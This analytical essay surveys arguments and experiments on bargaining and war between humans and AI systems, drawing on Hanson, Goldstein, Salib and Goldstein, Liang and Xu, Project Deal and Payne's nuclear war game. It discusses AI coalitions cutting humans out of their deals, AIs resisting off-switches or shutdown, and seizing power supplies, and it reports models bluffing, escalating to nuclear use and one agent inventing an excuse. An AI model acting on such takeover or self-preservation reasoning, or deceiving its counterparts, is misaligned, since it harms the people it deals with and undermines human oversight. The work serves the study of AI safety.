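Humans could end up in C's position. The economist Robin Hanson argues that law could protect them. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among advanced robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree would care much more about prices and whether anyone would steal their savings than about whether the inhabitants shared their values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will have few skills to sell but could live off their property. Hanson expects this to work if the robots use the same law among themselves as with humans.

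The robots could still agree to make an exception for humans. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why people don't rob retirees or kill everyone over 100, since the rest of society could easily do so. One reason is that organizing the first attack would make the next one easier, so everyone else would have to fear being the next victim. Another is that the victims' friends and business partners would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different target.

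Wei Dai replied in 2019 that AI systems able to merge their goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone laws that also covered humans. He added that even a comfortable retirement for humanity could mean losing most of the value the future might have held.

Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI systems to find some way to cut humans out of their deals, even if they keep their laws, have different designs and owners, and compete fiercely. He compared them to the European powers, which fought each other constantly yet managed to divide much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American who planned to register as a nation and sign treaties, expecting to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans, would have been disastrously wrong, he argued.

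The comparison shows that a group can keep order among its members without protecting outsiders, but not that this usually happens. Hanson's retirees, for example, are a weak group that keeps its property. The two cases differ in how closely the weak group is tied to the strong one. Hanson notes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, and that sharply segregated classes have often rebelled.

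The fear of being next also depends on whether there is an obvious place to stop. A society that robbed people over 100 could easily move on to people over 90. AI systems that robbed humans could stop at the line between humans and AI systems, and each system could be fairly confident that it was on the safe side. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends making the distinction between humans and robots less prominent than other distinctions and having both groups use the same institutions, which would help blur that line. His advice is more convincing as a plan than as a prediction, because AI systems that merged would have little use for those institutions.

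Matthew Barnett argues that AI systems might keep protecting the weak without being told to, because newer systems will surpass them too and they may not want to establish a custom of robbing the obsolete. This reason doesn't apply to a system that can upgrade itself or merge with its successors.

### Why humans and AI systems may bargain badly

Goldstein argues that war between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability is more likely than the usual arguments against war imply. Both sides would find it unusually hard to estimate who would win. Tests of AI ability often report the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, which is a poor guide to its chances in a war. Neither side has earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and familiar weapons may not work. Biological weapons, for example, don't affect software.

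Goldstein gives other reasons why humans and AI systems might disagree about the odds of winning, besides their different ways of analysing evidence. People who doubt that an AI could ever be a real opponent may treat their own victory as certain. Bluffing may also work better when nobody has a reliable estimate to check it against.

Humans and AIs would find it hard to trust each other's promises because AI abilities may grow quickly or in sudden jumps. They may also have to bargain over power. An AI that lets humans install an off-switch becomes weaker and can't be sure that humans will keep their side of the deal. Humans face the same problem if they agree to let an AI improve itself.

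Goldstein's third concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. He gives each side a choice between limited and total war:

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If q is the probability that the other side fights a total war, restraint is worth 0.4(1 − q) and total war is worth 0.3(1 − q) + 0.1q. Restraint is better only when q is below one-half. Human enemies have often gained enough confidence in each other's restraint from *focal points*, limits that stand out to both sides, such as a coastline or a ban on gas. Many of these limits depend on symmetry. For example, each army spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. But AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

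Goldstein's remedies include giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, and publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster. He also suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they have trouble acting together. That would make a coalition against humans less likely, but it might make the systems more likely to fight each other.

Two AI systems could share some of these problems, since they would have no history of war either. But they might be able to inspect each other's code and use it to make binding commitments. Human governments have no code to inspect, so better methods of commitment could help AI systems make peace with each other much sooner than with humans.

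### Contracts as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose to make peace pay through ordinary trade. Their starting model has two players, humans and AIs, who each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs to humans come first:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
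| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein consider whether humans could prevent this by promising AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. Suppose humans keep control of AIs that don't resist, but give them 1,500 of the 5,000 that control is worth. The AIs then get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if control were worth only 3,999 to humans, no transfer would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 and humans would be left with less than 2,999. Humans would also always be tempted to take the protections back.

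A contract not to fight would be no better, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to small contracts that courts can enforce. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. It would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

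The contract version is therefore a repeated game, although the starting model has only one round. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only require more exchanges. That is too optimistic, because discounting limits the total value of even endless trade. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With δ at 0.99, it is worth 300. The same limit applies if δ is the chance that the relationship survives each round.

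Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, trading is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. Contracts improve on the Prisoner's Dilemma by turning it into a problem of trust, but Goldstein's other paper gives reasons to think that trust would be scarce.

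Another writer kept the single round but changed the payoffs to reflect how much humans and an AI already depended on each other. With moderate dependence, peace was worth 3,500 to each, but the AI could get 4,000 by attacking peaceful humans, so war was still the only equilibrium. With deep dependence, peace was worth 4,000 and attacking peaceful humans got the AI only 3,000, so peace became an equilibrium alongside war.

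The two-player model hides conflicts within each side. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. They justify treating AIs as one player by arguing that many copies of the first such system might share a goal and act together. But several AI systems with different goals can trade with each other. If they attacked humans, they would lose only their trade with humans, and they might enforce their own contracts without human courts.

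Salib and Goldstein share part of this concern. They would deny AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, because large groups of coordinated copies might no longer have a reason to keep the peace. They would also withhold rights to self-improvement and full privacy, because war is more likely when one side's power grows suddenly or its abilities are hidden.

The evidence cited that trade encourages peace comes from research on humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people who had similar abilities and would continue to need each other.

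### What humans could offer

AI systems might still need humans even after becoming better than them at every task. Salib and Goldstein explain this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing her own taxes would lose her $500 in fees. This is an example of *comparative advantage*, where the choice of who does a job depends on what each party gives up to do it rather than on who does it better.

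Suppose an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. It might pay humans to maintain its machines so that it can use every chip to search for primes. If it is short of energy instead, this reason to pay humans disappears, because humans need energy to live and the AI could do the same work with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

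AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. It is answering a common objection to trade with superintelligent systems, which is that humans don't trade with ants because ants have little to offer. Even an unskilled creature can be useful if it can agree to move out of the way instead of having to be killed. Humans would gladly give ants sugar to stay out of their kitchens if ants could understand the offer. An AI could make offers to humans because they would be able to understand them.

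Communication makes trade possible, but a powerful AI may still gain more from theft. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with a simple test. Such an AI would seem to gain by taking a person's property if the property's value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeds the value of what the person would produce with it. If a plot of land is worth 100 to the AI, taking it costs 1, and the owner's work there is worth 60, the AI gains by taking it. The AI could avoid the fight by paying the owner to leave, but it need not offer much more than the 1 unit it saves.

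Barnett thinks compromise would usually serve AI systems better than conquest. In his example, a human hires an AI that wants paperclips, and the AI spends its wages on paperclips. A more capable AI could earn more, so it would have less need to steal. A takeover could fail or be discovered early, especially if it needed many allies, and the plotters might not survive. AI systems might also value the rule of law because it lets them make long-term plans. Humans could live on their investments without sharing the AI systems' values.

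One critic accepts that negotiation is likely but doubts that humans would like the terms. AI systems would have no selfish reason to concede more than they would lose in a war, and they might lose very little by poisoning the water or spreading a disease. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take roughly a twentieth of the world's land, not counting farms. A fraction of a percent of a future interstellar economy might be plenty for humans, but they would need a much larger share of what exists now. AI systems might be least willing to give up resources early on, because investing them then would speed up all their later growth.

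Early on, however, AI systems would also be less certain of winning, so humans could demand more. Humans would then need a way to make the deal last after the AI systems had become more powerful than humans.

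## How present AI systems bargain

Researchers have begun to test how language models bargain with each other, but have mostly studied the obstacles to a settlement one at a time. In price negotiations, the worst outcome is that both sides walk away. Simulated crises allow war but give neither side a way to make binding commitments. In program games, each side can read the other's strategy, but neither has any hidden strength to bluff about.

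### Bargaining over prices

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested bargaining with private information. A buyer and a seller negotiated the number of units in an order and the total price. Each unit cost $30 to make and sold to consumers for $60. Only the buyer knew whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. A buyer who expects high demand has a reason to pretend it is low, much as a weak B had a reason to pretend to be strong. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

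Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate against copies of themselves, 2,160 times in total. The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available profit, before counting losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while fully rational players would need 1.25. The prompts gave each side a discount factor, which sets how much value that side loses by waiting. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the same deal in the first. After this discount, the models lost 33.8% of the possible value, compared with 3.6% for rational players. Most of the loss came from slow haggling, and its size depends on the discount factors Liang and Xu chose rather than on real time, since an actual exchange between two models takes seconds.

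The high deal rate is weak evidence about whether private information would lead AI systems to war. Both sides got zero without a contract, so any profitable contract was better, and rational players would also have reached a deal every time. Unlike the strong B, which could do better by fighting, no buyer in this experiment could do better by refusing a profitable deal.

The models partly used their private information as the theory predicts. Liang and Xu classified the reasoning behind each turn and found that buyers with high demand imitated buyers with low demand in 13.8% of turns in an average negotiation. The reverse happened in 1.3%. However, the buyers imitated least when waiting harmed them most, which is when the theory predicts the most imitation.

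Weaker models often accepted a deal that was worse than no deal, the opposite mistake to fighting an unnecessary war. The prompts told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money. In the group of older and smaller models, one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini's rate was 36.2%. The rate was 0.6% in the middle group and zero for the companies' best models. The theory assumes that each party at least recognizes when a settlement beats its disagreement point, and the better models met that condition in this simple setting.

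*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found similarly high deal rates when 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, and the model turned down the offer in 72 of those. This count leaves out the 10.9% of sessions that models opened and never returned to. The models differed in how much they gained. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%, and no model pushed suppliers all the way down to their lowest acceptable price.

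### How models divide the gains

In Liang and Xu's game, the side that loses less by waiting can hold out for better terms. The models' bargaining only partly fit this pattern. The table compares the buyer's share of the profit when one side had a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4.

| Which side can better afford to wait | Buyer's share, rational players | Buyer's share, models |
|---|---|---|
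| Seller | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer | 91% | 71% |

All nine models moved towards an even split. If AI systems share this tendency, they may make incompatible demands less often, at least when an even split is easy to identify. The tendency would help less when the parties disagree about what counts as even, as in the dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

Models from different companies also split the profit differently. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer got 70% of the profit on average with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 40% with OpenAI's. These differences resemble the normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues studied in separately trained agents. But when the three companies' best models played each other, the differences affected who gained without causing breakdowns, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. *MERIT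 Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found some sign of breakdowns between different models in older systems, which generally reached deals more often with opponents from the same series. GPT-4o, for example, did so in four of five markets.

Stronger models usually get better terms from weaker ones of the same family. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 as the seller, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 earned more partly by holding out longer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and found that larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

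General ability predicts bargaining results less reliably when the models come from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model in Liang and Xu's study, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the other two companies' best models. Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer. An AI system that is better at most tasks could therefore be the weaker bargainer.

### Trading for real people

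*Project Deal* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, tested bargaining with real goods. Sixty-nine employees, each with a budget of $100, spent less than ten minutes each telling the company's Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. In December 2025, their Claude agents posted listings and haggled for a week in an office chat channel without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

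Anthropic ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are sizeable. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

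The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as the people with the stronger agent did (4.06 against 4.05, on a scale where 4 was even-handed). Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people rely on AI agents in negotiations with higher stakes, a weak party might get worse terms without realizing it.

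Project Deal also tested how well an agent can represent someone after learning only a little about their preferences. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, although one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The participants were volunteers from one company, the goods were cheap, and every agent was a version of Claude. The agents also didn't have to guard against broken promises, because the participants were colleagues who were expected to hand over the goods.

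### War games and broken promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players don't have to keep their promises, so the game resembles the commitment problem more closely than a sale does. In 2022, Meta's Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. The variant *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) let players earn points by spending on their populations instead of their armies. Language models achieved high joint scores, but an aggressive player could exploit them.

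The largest gap between theory and behaviour appears in a newer war game. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), also known as Project Kahn, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side announced what it would do and secretly chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

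Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulated accidents made its chosen attack more severe.

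In theory, a losing side should concede if it expects to lose more by fighting. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring is another possible explanation, because every game produced a winner and a loser, and there was no stated reward for a peaceful outcome. If the models cared only about finishing ahead, they had no bargaining range, just like two systems with a spite weight of 1. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same models would refuse concessions when both sides could gain from peace.

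Some games stayed limited. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon, although one side slowly lost territory. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. In both games, each side had a record of doing what it said it would do. That credibility can support a settlement, but it also made Claude's threats more alarming to its opponent.

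Threats generally worked badly. The opponent became less aggressive after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. The models also bluffed. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. The games therefore included both private information about resolve and promises that nobody could enforce, so their results cannot separate the effects of these two causes of war.

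In every game where one country was rising and another declining, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. But the instructions had told at least one side that "this opportunity may not come again", so the models didn't have to work out for themselves that waiting was dangerous. The games show that models can apply this reasoning when the situation calls for it, but not that they would start a preventive war unprompted.

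Deadlines had an especially large effect on GPT-5.2. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves, except in the last row.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games won by Claude | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Games won by Gemini | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation (all-out nuclear war = 1,000) | 175 | 900 |

A deadline removes the threat of later retaliation and turns a losing position into certain defeat, so a desperate attack looks more attractive. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. An opponent that had seen GPT-5.2 play only games without deadlines would have badly misjudged it. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had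 deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in behavior.

### Cooperation with and without shared code

Some models cooperate even when they have no way to make commitments. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small, openly available models play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. Cooperation should be hard to sustain when players keep changing opponents, because a betrayed player may never get the chance to retaliate. Under those conditions, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several of the models cooperated more than 80%.

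AI systems differ in how peaceful they are. Payne describes a set of tournaments from 2025 in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, whereas OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile groups where cooperating was disastrous for them. A system that cooperates regardless of what others do is safe to deal with but easy to exploit, so competition might remove it.

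To do well in a program game, a model has to understand its opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Step-by-step reasoning made the other models much more accurate, raising Mistral Small, for example, from 40% to 80% on the original code.

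An error rate of about one in eight would matter in a war. In the earlier example where a surprise attack succeeds 90% of the time, A should keep the peace only if it is at least about 88% sure that B will too. These programs were also short, and their writers had no reason to hide what the programs did. The models made more mistakes with programs that used randomness, which is a problem for Oesterheld's simulation method because it relies on randomness.

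Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game against each other. They told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. In each of ten stages, the agents saw their opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which played ten rounds. The programs could also read each other during play. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing.

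The agents allowed to deceive tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to write feints into their code, but they did not score substantially higher than their opponents. The honest agents often wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied the other side's approach. This supports the idea that readable strategies can protect a cooperative party, although the agents could also retaliate in later rounds, which can sustain cooperation even without shared code. Each program was binding for only one stage, so an agent that had misjudged its opponent could write a better program for the next, whereas two AI systems that went to war might not get another chance.

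### Reasoning about safe Pareto improvements

It is less clear whether models can work out how to limit the damage when bargaining fails. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported for the Center on Long-Term Risk that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. He called this finding anecdotal and gave no figures. Models helped with some tasks, and he thought that number might grow quickly.

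The center planned tests for several kinds of mistake. A model might recommend a binding commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement, or fail to suggest such an improvement when it would clearly help. It might misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is, reject the idea because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives, or treat disputed questions as settled. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, then to games such as Welfare Diplomacy and Project Kahn. DiGiovanni thought clear mistakes might appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and was uncertain how well results from current models would apply to later ones.

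### The influence of prompts and training

Most of these experiments assign a goal by prompt, so they test how a model pursues someone else's instructions, whereas the theory concerns systems with lasting goals of their own. This difference matters because Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly. A model that never concedes in a game, or that readily agrees to a price, may have no stake in the result.

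Small changes in the rules or the prompt can also alter the results. When Liang and Xu let two copies of GPT-5-mini exchange only numerical offers, without messages, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%. The experiment's main conditions explained only about 15% of the variation in how models divided the profit, and the discount factors in the prompt accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

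A company could use this by telling its agent to be more patient than the company is. The agent would then have a reason to hold out, like Schelling's house buyer after his bet. In the experiment, each agent knew the other's discount factor, but in a real negotiation, the other side could dismiss a claim of patience as a bluff unless it had some way to check the agent's instructions.

Other evidence on instructions is mixed. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices set by the people who gave that instruction. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people could refine their agents' prompts repeatedly. According to Liang and Xu, the paper covers 182,812 negotiations and identifies the strategy in the prompt as a central influence on results.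 A carefully developed strategy may affect results more than an instruction to be aggressive.

Models also learn from human writing about negotiation and war. During Project Deal, one Claude agent apologized for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. In Payne's games, the models wrote about the danger of looking weak to rivals, a concern leaders have in many histories of the Cold War. The prompts had also described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Payne suggests that the models' willingness to use tactical nuclear weapons may come partly from Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable. If so, the experiments partly measure how well models imitate human negotiators and leaders. AI systems that learned to bargain mainly by competing with each other could behave quite differently.
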